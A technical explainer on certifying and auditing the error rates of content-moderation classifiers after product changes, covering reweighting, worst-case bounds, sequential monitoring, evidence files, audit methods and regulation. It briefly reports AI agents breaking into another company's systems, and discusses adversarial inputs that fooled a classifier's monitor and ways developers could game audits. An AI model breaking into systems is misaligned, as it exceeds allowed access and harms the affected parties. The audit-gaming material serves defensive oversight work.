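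File type clearly separates the groups here, but new kinds of input can also arrive through an old channel, such as spreadsheets among long documents. The developer then needs a rule, fixed before it looks at the labels, for deciding which messages go into the freshly labelled group. The rule should put doubtful cases in that group, because the bound may be wrong if an unfamiliar message is reweighted instead, while labelling a familiar message is merely unnecessary work.

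Combining the text and image rates is harder for false negatives. The formula would require the share of harmful messages that contain images, which nobody can measure without first finding the harmful messages. Certifying text and images separately against the same limit is simpler, as with short chats and long documents in a staged rollout.

### Assuming a worst case

A developer with no labels from the new population can still get a bound by assuming the population hasn't changed much. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) construct prediction sets that have almost exactly the intended coverage for every population within a chosen distance of the old one.

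The simplest distance is total variation, the largest difference between two populations in the probability of any event. One such event is the classifier blocking a message, so if the population of harmless messages has shifted by at most ρ, the false positive rate has risen by at most ρ. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for conformal prediction, where the worst-case coverage is the old coverage minus the distance.

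For file uploads, the distance is 18 percentage points, because long documents rose from 2% to 20% of harmless messages. Adding this to the old bound of 0.67% gives a limit of 18.67%, far above the true rate of 1.2%, because the limit must cover the case where the classifier blocks every additional long document. For the lock-picking rule, the distance is only 0.6 points, the share of harmless messages that are newly permitted questions. The limit of 1.27% is close to the true rate of 1.17% because the classifier does block all of those questions.

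Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, reduce the waste by treating changes in inputs and labels separately. They correct for the change in inputs with weights estimated from unlabelled data, and keep the worst-case allowance only for the change in labels. If the error limit were 1% and the allowance for labels were a total variation distance of 0.4 percentage points, the developer would calculate the weighted threshold for an error rate of 0.6%. If the distance were one point or more, no finite threshold would be safe.

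However, the distance applies to each input separately. If raters become slightly stricter about everything, the chance that a given message counts as harmful might change by a fraction of a percentage point. A new rule on lock-picking changes that chance from 100% to 0% for the messages it covers, so the required distance is 100 percentage points, even if those messages are very rare. The method therefore suits gradual changes in judgment better than rewritten policies.

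#### Who can justify the distance?

The guarantee holds only if the chosen distance is large enough to cover the actual shift, and unlabelled data can't confirm that it covers changes in how labels relate to inputs. Cauchois and colleagues call estimating the expected future shift an essential component of their method and develop estimators for it. But any estimate made before a launch must rely on variation in the old data or on earlier launches, and the introduction of image uploads may resemble neither.

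A long record of similar launches would be better evidence. If the developer had measured the distance at 19 launches, and the next launch was no more likely than any of those to have the largest distance, the probability that its distance would exceed all 19 would be at most 5%. Few developers are likely to have labels from before and after each of that many comparable launches. For a policy change, the developer could measure the distance by relabelling old messages, but it could also use those labels to bound the error rate directly, without assuming a worst case.

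The developer also has an incentive to choose a small distance, because a large one makes the certificate fail. A more useful approach is to report the largest distance at which the certificate would still hold. With an old bound of 0.67% and a limit of 1%, that is 0.33 percentage points, or about one harmless message in 300. People who know the product can then judge whether a launch could have changed more than that, as file uploads did when they changed about one in six.

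## Detecting after launch that the guarantee has lapsed

Traffic keeps changing after a launch, so a certificate that was correct on the first day can be false a few weeks later. A developer can watch for changes in the inputs or check whether the error rate has exceeded its limit, but only the second tests whether the certificate still holds. Inputs can change harmlessly, as when long documents become rarer and the false positive rate falls. The error rate can also exceed its limit while users send the same messages, as with the rewritten lock-picking rule.

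It is hard to guess which changes will harm accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tested a model trained on clean handwritten digits on distorted ones. Of the three distortions they show, only moving the digit within the image consistently harmed accuracy, although it looks the mildest to a human. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, point out that automatic measures of input drift don't show the direction or size of a change in performance. Without assumptions about the shift, the developer has to keep labelling a random sample of live traffic to detect a lapse.

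### A labelled audit with a betting test

Suppose people label a random 5% of messages, and the developer keeps the harmless ones to check the false positive rate. The developer can then run the earlier betting test in reverse, with the gambler betting that the error rate is above the limit. The capital again starts at 1, and each harmless message multiplies it by 1 + ν · (L − alpha), where L is 1 if the message was blocked and 0 otherwise. The gambler still chooses the stake ν using only the earlier messages, but ν can now range from 0 to 1/alpha. If the capital reaches 1/delta, which is 20 when delta is 5%, the developer raises the alarm.

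With a 1% limit and a stake of 0.2, each harmless message that the classifier blocks raises the capital by about 20%, and each one that gets through lowers it by 0.2%.

If the true rate is at most 1%, L − alpha is zero or negative on average, so no bet can raise the expected capital, even if the gambler chooses when to stop. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. The expected capital is still at most 1, but it is also at least 20 times the probability of ever reaching 20, so that probability is at most 1 in 20. This result, Ville's inequality, holds for the whole audit, so the developer can check the capital after every message.

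Repeating an ordinary test every week makes false alarms accumulate. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, 52 weekly tests on separate samples, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 93% chance of producing at least one. Podkopaev and Ramdas show the same problem when a developer repeatedly tests a growing sample. The false-alarm rate of a standard bell-curve bound quickly exceeded the intended 10%, while a betting bound stayed within it. Dividing delta among the tests restores validity but makes later tests much less sensitive. Under one schedule they tried, in which each test's share shrinks with the square of its position, the 52nd test would get a delta of about 1 in 90,000.

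The guarantee also relies on alpha being a fixed number. Leong ran the same kind of test on unlabelled scores, comparing them with an average estimated from 500 old scores. False alarms occurred in 1.0% to 4.5% of simulated streams, but in at most 0.8% when the average was known exactly.

#### How long a breach goes unnoticed

The stake affects the speed of the test but not its validity. A stake of about 0.2 is best if the rate has risen to 1.2%. A stake of 1 is best for a rate of 2%, but at 1.2% it would usually drive the capital towards zero, even though the classifier is over its limit. The developer can adjust the stake as labels arrive. These are the average delays with the best constant stake, a 1% limit and a delta of 5%, if the audit begins when the rate rises:

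| New false positive rate | Harmless messages labelled before the alarm | Harmless messages screened by then | Wrong blocks beyond the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 16,000 | 320,000 | 640 |
| 2% | 830 | 17,000 | 170 |
| 5% | 90 | 1,700 | 70 |

A small breach can do more damage than a large one because it can go undetected for longer. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds, for a different detector, that the expected detection delay is longer when the error rate rises by less.

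False negatives are harder to audit. If the limit on the false-negative rate is 10% and the true rate has doubled to 20%, it takes about 70 harmful messages to trigger the alarm. When 0.1% of traffic is harmful, finding that many means labeling about 70,000 messages.

A long quiet period before the breach lengthens the delay. At a false positive rate of 0.57% and a constant stake of 0.2, labelling 10,000 harmless messages typically reduces the capital to about one 15,000th, and the gambler must win back all of this loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every time point and raises the alarm when any of the tests does. But this guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/delta. With one message per time point and a delta of 5%, that is 20 messages, so delta has to be far smaller. A simpler option is to start a new test at each launch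 and divide delta among the planned launches.

#### Using the audit to renew the certificate

The error rate may exceed its limit even if this test raises no alarm. To show that the rate is within the limit, the developer needs a confidence sequence, which is a range for the error rate that is valid at every moment. The developer can build one by running a betting test against every possible rate, in both directions, and keeping the rates that no test has rejected. The certificate has lapsed if the lower end of the range rises above 1%, and the developer can renew it if the upper end falls below 1%. With a delta of 5% in each direction, renewal takes about 2,700 harmless labels when the true rate is 0.57%, and about 14,000 when it is 0.8%.

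This construction assumes a constant error rate. For a rate that drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, which tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same average. This average can stay under the limit long after the current rate has exceeded it. If the false positive rate is 0.57% for six months and then jumps to 1.2%, the average won't pass 1% for about another 13 months, assuming steady traffic. This is another reason to restart the audit at each launch.

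### Betting on conformal scores

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bets on changes in the scores of labelled inputs instead of counting mistakes. Each new input gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration scores at least as high as its own. If nothing has changed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler multiplies the capital by 1 + ε · (p − 0.5), where ε = −1 is a bet on small p-values and ε = 1 is a bet on large ones. The record of the gambler's capital is a conformal test martingale, and Ville's inequality limits its false alarms too.

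The ordinary martingale reacts to any change, even a helpful one. On medical spending data, it raised an alarm after a shift that had made the model's intervals contain the truth more often. Prinster and colleagues therefore weight the p-values by importance and keep re-estimating the weights from incoming data. If the weights are right, a change in the inputs alone (covariate shift) no longer causes an alarm. An alarm therefore means that the weights are wrong or that the relationship between inputs and labels has changed (conditional shift). A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, helps to distinguish these causes. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, conditional shift is the likelier cause.

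The weighted version of the test could badly mislead a developer who keeps a fixed threshold. The file-upload example is pure covariate shift, so with correct weights the test would probably not raise an alarm while the false positive rate rose from 0.57% to 1.2%. *WATCH* avoids this problem by recomputing its prediction sets with the same weights. The developer would need to recompute the content classifier's threshold in the same way.

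Prinster and colleagues compared detection speeds on three datasets with conditional shift, allowing a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The weighted martingale took an average of 116 to 190 labelled inputs to detect the shift, compared with 537 to 803 for the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. When both methods controlled only the average time between false alarms, the gap nearly disappeared on two of the datasets (102 inputs against 111, and 156 against 154). The martingale is also easier to trigger, because it responds to any change in the scores, while the other test requires evidence that the error rate has risen.

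### Alarms without labels

A developer who can't collect labels might monitor only the classifier's scores. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. The monitor raised an alarm when the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions passed a threshold, which Leong had set using 50 streams with no shift.

The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of 800 runs, which covered four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift. To succeed, it had to raise an alarm after the shift began and raise none on a matching stream without a shift. With the 100-score window, the average delay was about 40 inputs. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 shifted streams, so the failures were all false alarms.

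These figures measure how well the monitor detects constructed changes in scores, not how well it detects a loss of accuracy. Each stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed. For one kind of shift, the software cut the texts so short that 200 of the 300 contained only harmless padding, yet the monitor still raised alarms.

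Score monitoring also missed the failure that matters most for false negatives. Leong streamed 22 attacks optimized to fool one of the classifiers. That classifier scored most of them near zero, like ordinary harmless messages, and its monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. Score monitoring is also weak at detecting rare abuse. In a simulation, shifted prompts had to make up at least 20% of traffic before the monitor with the 100-score window caught them 80% of the time.

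Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can cause false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%. After a launch, though, representative traffic consists of the new users' messages, and calibrating on those would make the shift part of the baseline.

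#### Inferring performance from confidence

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check for a drop in accuracy without new labels. A small model, trained on old labelled data, estimates the probability that each of the classifier's decisions is correct, using signals such as the classifier's confidence. The filter averages these probabilities separately over the old and new inputs. It returns "suitable" only if a statistical test rules out a drop in estimated accuracy larger than a chosen margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise. This is a better default for a certificate than a drift alarm's, because a lack of evidence doesn't count as a pass.

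The method works only if the estimated probabilities are also right, on average, for the new population. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure this without assumptions about how the two populations differ. If a classifier makes high-confidence errors on uploaded spreadsheets, the filter may still classify it as suitable.

The filter also tests overall accuracy, which is an insensitive measure here. On one image dataset, the filter detected every accuracy drop of more than three percentage points, but file uploads in the running example lower accuracy by only about 0.6 points. Białek and colleagues' estimator can estimate the false positive rate directly, but it assumes covariate shift, so it would also miss a change in policy.

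### Messages screened before the alarm

Priye and colleagues also tested a monitor in their virtual-assistant experiment, with labels for 5% of the traffic. It checked two signals at 40 points and divided its allowed false-alarm rate among the checks. It detected a 2.5% conditional shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If a probe is a single request, 2,000 probes yield about 100 labels, and the shift would add only two or three errors to those.

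Priye and colleagues conclude that monitoring reacts too slowly to protect traffic already served. An alarm can stop further harm, but it can't undo earlier wrong blocks or harmful answers. After an alarm, the developer should therefore withdraw the certificate retroactively to the last date on which labels supported it, not just from the day of the alarm. Temporarily raising the threshold after a launch would reduce wrong blocks while the audit collects labels, but it would also let more harmful messages through.

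### When a certificate should expire

Since monitoring is slow, a certificate needs expiry rules that don't depend on detecting a breach. The developer should write these rules before launch, when it is less tempting to explain away an inconvenient result.

The most useful rule is that a certificate expires when a named product event occurs, such as a new file type, language or user group, a rewritten policy, a new classifier version, or a change to truncation or the tokenizer. The developer knows the date of each event in advance and need not wait for an alarm. If short chats and long documents have separate certificates, a change to file uploads need only end the one for long documents.

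A labelled audit that shows the error rate is above its limit should end the certificate immediately. An alarm based only on scores should instead start a fresh round of labelling with a deadline, and the certificate should lapse if the new labels don't support it by then. Ending the certificate at every score alarm would penalize the developer for harmless changes and encourage them to make the monitor less sensitive.

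A fixed expiry date covers slow changes that trigger no alarm. Which dates are practical depends on the labelling rate. With 100 harmless items labelled a day, a classifier with a true false positive rate of 0.57% can renew its 1% certificate in about 27 days on average, so expiry every two months is reasonable. At a true rate of 0.8%, renewal takes about 138 days, and the same schedule would usually leave the classifier uncertified. Certificates on false negatives need earlier expiry dates, although they take longer to renew.

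If the certificate rests on reweighted old labels, it should also expire when the effective sample size falls below a level fixed in advance. In the file-upload example, the 20,000 old labels have an effective sample size of about 15,000 when long documents make up 10% of harmless messages, 7,500 at 20% and 2,400 at 40%. The developer can recalculate this every week without using up any of delta, because the calculation depends only on the inputs, not on the classifier's mistakes. A high effective sample size doesn't show that the certificate still holds, because a conditional shift leaves the effective sample size unchanged and badly estimated weights can inflate it.

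## What a developer must document for an independent check

The expiry rules and the rest of the certificate protect outsiders only if someone other than the developer can check that the developer kept to them. An outsider who reads that a classifier blocks at most 1% of harmless messages, with 95% confidence, can't tell whether the sample was random, whether the labels were right, or how many failed attempts came before the one that passed. The developer therefore needs an evidence file with enough records for an outsider to repeat the calculation.

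### The evidence file

Each step of the proof assumes something, so the steps determine what the file must contain.

| Record | Step of the proof that needs it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Defining the error rate that the bound limits | The developer reports whichever measure looks best |
| Classifier, threshold and pipeline versions | Treating the error rate as one fixed number | The certified program is not the one in use |
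| Description of the product change | Assuming covariate shift or label shift | The weights correct for the wrong kind of shift |
| Sampling frame and dates | Drawing independently from the named population | Some customers or weeks are missing |
| Labelling policy and rater agreement | Deciding which decisions count as mistakes | Raters' errors hide the classifier's errors |
| Row-level table | Counting or weighting the mistakes | Nobody can recompute the bound |
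| Weight-estimation data and code | Applying the reweighting identity | An error in the weights goes unnoticed |
| Overlap and effective sample size | Dividing by the old population's probabilities | A handful of messages decides the result |
| Random seeds | Making a single random draw | The developer repeats the draw until it passes |
| Every threshold and sample tried | Keeping the total error probability within delta | The developer reports only the lucky attempt |
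| Expiry rules | Tying the claim to a period | An old certificate outlives its population |

The claim needs exact wording because vague terms can be measured in more than one way. EU law asks social networks to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, and Wei and colleagues warn that a company free to choose its own metric and test data could report the figure that suits it best. The file should give the number of harmful messages blocked, harmful messages let through, harmless messages blocked and harmless messages let through. Wei and colleagues point out that these four counts are enough to calculate any of the usual measures.

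The developer can identify versions by recording a hash of every file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) records hashes of its table of claims and its container image (a packaged copy of the software environment), so readers can confirm which inputs produced each number. A developer should also record hashes of the classifier's weights, the tokenizer and the truncation rule.

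The sampling frame is the list from which the developer drew its messages, and the developer should document everything the list leaves out. If 10% of harmless messages come from business customers whose contracts forbid anyone to read them, the certificate covers only the other 90%, and the developer should state that limit in its claim.

A single figure for rater agreement can mislead when harm is rare. Suppose two raters each mark 100 of 10,000 messages as harmful, but only 20 messages appear on both lists. They agree on 98.4% of all messages, yet on only 20 of the 180 that at least one of them marked. The developer should report agreement separately for messages that at least one rater marked as harmful.

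The row-level table has one line for every message in the sample, including those the classifier handled correctly:

| Row | Week | Group | Score | Label | Sampling probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 12 May | Short | 0.11 | Harmless | 0.2% | 0.82 |
| 418 | 12 May | Long | 0.87 | Harmless | 0.2% | 10 |
| 419 | 19 May | Short | 0.84 | Harmless | 0.2% | 0.82 |

With a threshold of 0.80, rows 418 and 419 are false positives. An auditor can recompute the weighted false positive rate from these columns, and correct it if some messages were more likely to be selected than others.

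The developer also needs to document evidence for the weights. For file uploads, that evidence is the number of long documents in the old and new logs, plus the code used to count them. If the method needs an upper limit on the weights, the developer should also explain where that limit came from.

The developer should document failed attempts because each one was another chance to pass by luck. Reporting only the best of five separate samples can raise the risk of a wrong certificate from 5% to 23%.

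### Fixing the choices before seeing the labels

Priye and colleagues list four things a developer must fix before drawing the certification sample: the score function, the reporting groups, the order in which it tests thresholds, and the population. By changing any of these after seeing the results, a developer could turn a failure into a pass.

- If the developer retrains the classifier after seeing which messages it wrongly blocked, the new scores may suit those messages in particular.
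- If long documents fail their own certificate, the developer can merge them with short chats. In the old population, this would hide a 4% false positive rate inside an average of 0.57%.
- If some thresholds fail, the developer can leave them off the list and never reach the failure at which it should have stopped.
- If a sample of 20,000 harmless messages contains 190 false positives, the classifier fails the 1% limit. But the developer might notice that one customer sent 400 of the messages and accounts for 20 of the false positives. If it now decides that this customer is "not typical", 170 false positives remain in 19,600 messages, and the classifier passes.

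None of this requires bad faith. An engineer can usually find a sensible reason to drop an awkward customer.

To show when it made its choices, the developer can write them into a plan and file the plan's hash with an outside body before labelling begins. The plan can stay secret until the audit, when the auditor recomputes the hash and compares it with the one on file.

The outside body matters because a hash proves that a document hasn't changed since someone hashed it, but not when they hashed it, as *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out. The dates in a software project's history are also weak evidence, since they come from the author's own computer. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a paper on classifying conflicts between laws, registered its plan with the Open Science Framework, which adds its own timestamp and keeps the original when an author files a revision. The researchers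 also derived their random seeds from the hash of an earlier registered plan, so they could not choose seeds that gave favorable results. A developer could set the seed for rejection sampling in the same way.

A timestamp doesn't show whether anyone looked at the results early. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), the researchers deposited their protocol with an outside archive and planned to evaluate nothing until all sixty training runs had finished. They disclosed that their software instead evaluated each model as it finished, so people had seen outcomes before the team corrected an error in a denominator and issued its verdict.

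*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) guarded against this with a lock in the code that blocked access to the test data unless the registered plan was present and unmodified. Such a lock is better at preventing accidents than cheating, because whoever wrote it can remove it. It is safest to register the plan before the labels exist.

A developer who reweights old labels has already used them for the old certificate, so it knows which 16 long documents the classifier wrongly blocked. If it now decides where "long" begins, it could place the boundary so that six of the 16 count as short. The weights would hardly change, but the estimated false positive rate would fall from 1.2% to about 0.92%. The developer can avoid the suspicion that it chose the boundary to lower the rate by using group definitions it registered before the first certificate, or by keeping part of each labelled sample sealed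 until the next launch. The file should also list which samples the developer has already explored; *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) marks such data as used.

### Four levels of check

An auditor can test the evidence file in four ways, which differ mainly in how much they take on trust.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the bound | Wrong formulas, arithmetic mistakes, results that depend on a few rows | False labels, invented scores, missing rows | Row-level table and code, without message text |
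| Blind relabelling of a random subsample | Careless or slanted labels | Missing rows, a sample from the wrong population | Original text of the chosen messages |
| Sampling new traffic independently | Missing rows, failed shift assumptions, an outdated certificate | Rare kinds of harm, messages absent from the logs | Live logs and permission to read them |
| Querying the classifier directly | A live system that differs from the certified one | How common each kind of message is | The live system, preferably with scores |

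#### Recomputing the bound

This check takes little work, and the auditor doesn't have to read anyone's messages, but a developer could pass it with a false table. Suppose a sample of new traffic contains 20,000 harmless messages and 200 harmful ones, and the classifier blocks 240 of the harmless messages and 180 of the harmful ones. Its false positive rate is 1.2%, which is over the 1% limit. A dishonest developer could relabel 70 of the 240 false positives as harmful. The table would then show 170 false positives among 19,930 harmless messages, a rate of about 0.85%, which passes, and every sum in the table would be correct.

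An auditor's independence doesn't help if all the evidence comes from the developer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an audit by its weakest part. Even if a regulator appoints the auditor, the audit gets a grade of zero if the auditor uses the company's own model to examine the company's logs.

#### Blind relabelling

New raters label a sample of messages without seeing the original label, the score or the classifier's decision. In the example, an auditor who picks 400 of the 20,200 rows at random would probably find only one or two of the 70 false labels, which would look like ordinary disagreement. But all 70 are among the 250 messages that the table lists as blocked and harmful, so relabelling 100 of those at random would find about 28. The auditor should therefore concentrate on rows where a wrong label would help the developer, and check a smaller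 random sample of the rest. For a false negative rate, the suspicious rows are the messages that the classifier let through and the raters called harmless.

The developer must not choose which rows are checked. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on secret test sets for language models, proposes that the owner commit to every item before the auditor opens a few and tests their quality. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) describe a method in which neither side chooses the rows.

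1. The developer adds a secret random string to each row and hashes the result. Without the random string, an outsider could guess a short message, hash the guess and see whether it matched.
2. The developer signs the list of hashes and sends it to several independent servers, which record when it arrived.
3. A public service, run jointly by many organizations, issues a new random number every three seconds. The number issued two rounds after the commitment decides which rows the developer must reveal.
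4. Anyone can then check that the revealed rows match both the hashes and the random number. If the developer fails to reveal a chosen row, it fails the audit.

If each row has a 10% chance of selection, the check has a better than 99% chance of selecting at least one of 50 bad rows, but only a 10% chance of selecting a single bad row. A developer could also try to register several versions of the same table and show only the one with the most favorable draw. With ten bad rows in 1,000, five hidden attempts raise the chance of avoiding detection from 35% to 88%. The servers therefore accept only one commitment under each agreed name, which prevents repeated attempts as long as at least one of the required servers is honest.

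#### Sampling new traffic

The auditor can repeat the fresh-label method with its own random sample and its own raters. This tests the population, the labels and the shift assumptions together, but it needs as many labels as the developer would have needed.

The auditor still depends on the logs being complete. Karamuk and colleagues stress that a random sample from a list can show the quality of the listed items but not whether any items are missing. The export software can also distort the sample. If it returns at most 1,000 messages per customer, the auditor will see too few messages from large customers, just as the developer did. Comparing the size of the logs with a separate count, such as billing records, would reveal a large gap.

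#### Querying the classifier

The most useful queries are messages from the row-level table, because the same program should give the same message the same score. If the live system sends 5% of its traffic to a different model with visibly different scores, 100 replayed messages have a 99% chance of including at least one scored by that model. If it sends only 1%, the chance is 63%. *API-TAIL* (2026), which tries to detect language-model providers secretly substituting cheaper models, also treats small shares as the hard case. It adds that honest providers may run the same model in different ways, so the auditor must decide beforehand which differences are acceptable.

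The auditor should ask for scores as well as decisions. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained detectors on about 1,050 small classifiers and tested them on others. Detectors given only the final decision did no better than chance, however much data or computing power they had. Those given the raw score did better, and those given the model's internal numbers did better still. Replaying messages is easier because the auditor already has a score to compare with, but an auditor who learns only "blocked" or "allowed" loses much of that advantage.

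An auditor can't establish the false positive rate by querying the classifier, because the messages an auditor puts together are not a random sample of what users send. The developer might also recognize the auditor's account and treat it differently. The developer must commit to its classifier before it learns what the test messages are. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider who knows the audit data in advance can pass with over 99% accuracy, using a model that is less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same source.

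### Auditing the file-upload certificate

Suppose the developer re-certifies after launching file uploads, but collects no new labels. It reweights its 20,000 old harmless messages, gives up on the 1% limit and certifies a false positive rate of at most 2%, with 95% confidence.

The auditor first recomputes the weighted estimate from the row-level table and gets 1.2%, matching the developer's figure. The upper limit, from separate exact bounds for short and long messages, is about 1.8%, so the arithmetic supports the 2% claim.

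Next, the auditor checks which rows contribute most to the estimate. The 400 long messages are 2% of the table, but they account for two thirds of the estimate and about 96% of its variance. The sampling dates end before the launch, so all 400 are pasted texts, and the certificate depends on the assumption that the classifier treats uploaded files the same way.

The auditor can calculate how wrong this assumption would have to be. If r is the share of harmless long messages that the classifier now blocks, the claim is true as long as

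0.80 × 0.5% + 0.20 × r ≤ 2%,

which means that r can be at most 8%, twice the rate for pasted text. Short chats rest on a similar assumption, but their rate would have to triple, to 1.5%, to break the limit. New spreadsheets and scanned contracts could plausibly double the rate for long messages. It is harder to see why uploads would triple it for short chats.

The auditor asks for fresh labels on 400 harmless long messages from after the launch. It fixes that number in advance and divides delta equally between short and long messages. The old short messages give an upper limit of 0.61%, so the certificate remains valid if the upper limit for long messages is no more than about 7.6%. To meet that condition, the classifier can block at most 19 of the 400. If uploads behave like pasted text, the chance of that is about 82%.

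If the classifier blocks 17, the limit for long messages is 6.7% and the combined limit is 1.83%, so the certificate stands and is now supported by evidence about uploads. If the classifier blocks 38, the estimated overall rate is 2.3% and the auditor should reject the certificate. Blocking 38 doesn't prove that the overall rate is above 2%, since the true rate for long messages could be as low as 7.2%, which would put the overall rate at about 1.8%. But the auditor doesn't need that proof, because the developer has to show that the rate is below 2%.

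Relabelling all 20,000 old messages would have cost 50 times as much and revealed nothing about uploads.

### Privacy, trade secrets and selective disclosure

Developers have good reasons not to hand over everything. Users' messages are private, the classifier is valuable, and attackers could use a list of harmful messages with their scores to learn which wording gets through. A developer with something to hide could give the same reasons.

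#### Tables without content

Anyone can recompute the bound without seeing message text, and without individual rows if the weights depend only on groups. In that case, the false positive count, size and weight of each of the two groups are enough to recompute the 1.2%. The developer can publish those six numbers and show the row-level table only to the auditor. Before publishing, the developer should merge very small groups, because a group of three messages may identify the customer who sent them.

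#### Secure access and third-party custody

The auditor can do the relabelling in a clean room, an isolated environment where people can examine confidential material but not take it away. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends clean rooms with no outside network connection and no way to export data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies already use clean rooms to examine each other's records before a merger. It adds that a secure testing environment should also prevent the audited company from watching or influencing the auditor's tests.

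A developer can give outside investigators access and still limit what they examine or report. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they could address only seven questions agreed in advance, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An auditor of a classifier should list such restrictions next to its conclusion, including whether it could choose the rows it checked, because finding no errors means little if it couldn't.

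Alternatively, an independent custodian can hold the messages and labels. The custodian can release a few rows to an auditor and keep other labels sealed until the next launch, so the developer can't adjust the classifier to them. But everyone must trust the custodian not to make mistakes or collude with the developer.

#### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory and sign a statement of exactly which program ran, a procedure called attestation. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use this to test a model without showing its weights to the auditor or the test data to the model's owner. The hardware signs hashes of the model, the test code and the data along with the result, and anyone can look up the signed record in a public log.

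Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a fairly small language model, about 100 times more slowly than an ordinary graphics processor would have. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the ordinary processor. A certification sample of 20,000 messages, at 200 tokens each, would still be affordable at about $230, but a single machine would need 25 days to process it. The researchers expect hardware with secure graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five. Users still have to trust the company that made the hardware.

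A zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, removes even that need for trust. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) has the developer commit to its data and weights, then prove the result of a calculation an auditor requests. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) uses such a proof to show that a hidden model's stated confidence differs from its actual accuracy by less than a public limit.

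The computation needed to produce a proof depends on the size of the model. For small models that work on tables of data, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports proofs that take less than a second to produce. For language models with tens of billions of parameters, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls the computation prohibitive, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it reviewed offered such proofs as a product. A developer could probably prove today that a committed table contains at most 176 false positives, because that only requires counting, but proving that a large classifier produced the scores in the table is much harder.

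#### When the developer leaves things out

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For an error rate, this means counting every withheld row as a mistake. The original certification found 114 false positives in 20,000 messages and would have allowed up to 176. The developer could therefore withhold up to 62 of the rows it had counted as correct, for privacy or any other reason, and keep its certificate. That is enough to protect a few sensitive messages, but too few to hide a serious problem.

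The auditor can't count rows that it doesn't know exist. *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes this problem in a scheme for banks, where an examiner's random number determines which loan records the bank must use in its proof. The bank can't choose the records once it has the number, but it can filter the pool beforehand, and the proof will still pass verification. The remedy is to make the bank commit to the complete pool before the examiner issues the number.

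The developer of a content classifier would need to hash each day's full log when the day ends and lodge the hash outside the company, before anyone knows which days an auditor will sample. The developer could then no longer delete awkward messages from the log without detection. It could still avoid logging them at all, and only hardware attestation of the logging program, or a separate count of the traffic, would make that difficult.

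## What laws and audit schemes require

Regulators have begun to ask companies for error rates, but none of the main schemes requires everything in such an evidence file. The schemes differ on whether a company must report an error rate, whether it must measure the rate again after a change, and whether an outsider can check the result.

| Scheme | Error rate reported? | Measured again after a change? | Checked by an outsider? |
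|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, publicly | On fixed dates, whatever has changed | Yearly audit, largest platforms only |
| UK accreditation of detection tools | Yes, to the accreditor | Developers must show how they manage updates | The accreditor grades the developer's evidence |
| US change control plans for medical devices | Yes, to the regulator | Yes, for changes planned in advance | The regulator reviews the plan |
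| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, to the system's users | After a substantial modification | By an outside body in some cases |

Only the first two schemes are aimed at content moderation. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, so a classifier that screens messages to an AI assistant may fall outside it.

### The Digital Services Act

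Article 15 of the DSA requires companies to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Most report once a year. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months and must give separate figures for each official EU language.

The DSA doesn't define "accuracy". It leaves companies free to choose the metric and the test data, and Wei and colleagues point out that it also doesn't settle what counts as a correct decision. For a better reading, they turn to the AI Act, which uses the same word. A footnote in the expert guidelines behind that act warns that accuracy may not be the most appropriate measure. Wei and colleagues conclude that platforms should report precision and recall. Recall is the share of harmful items that the system catches, or one minus the false negative rate.

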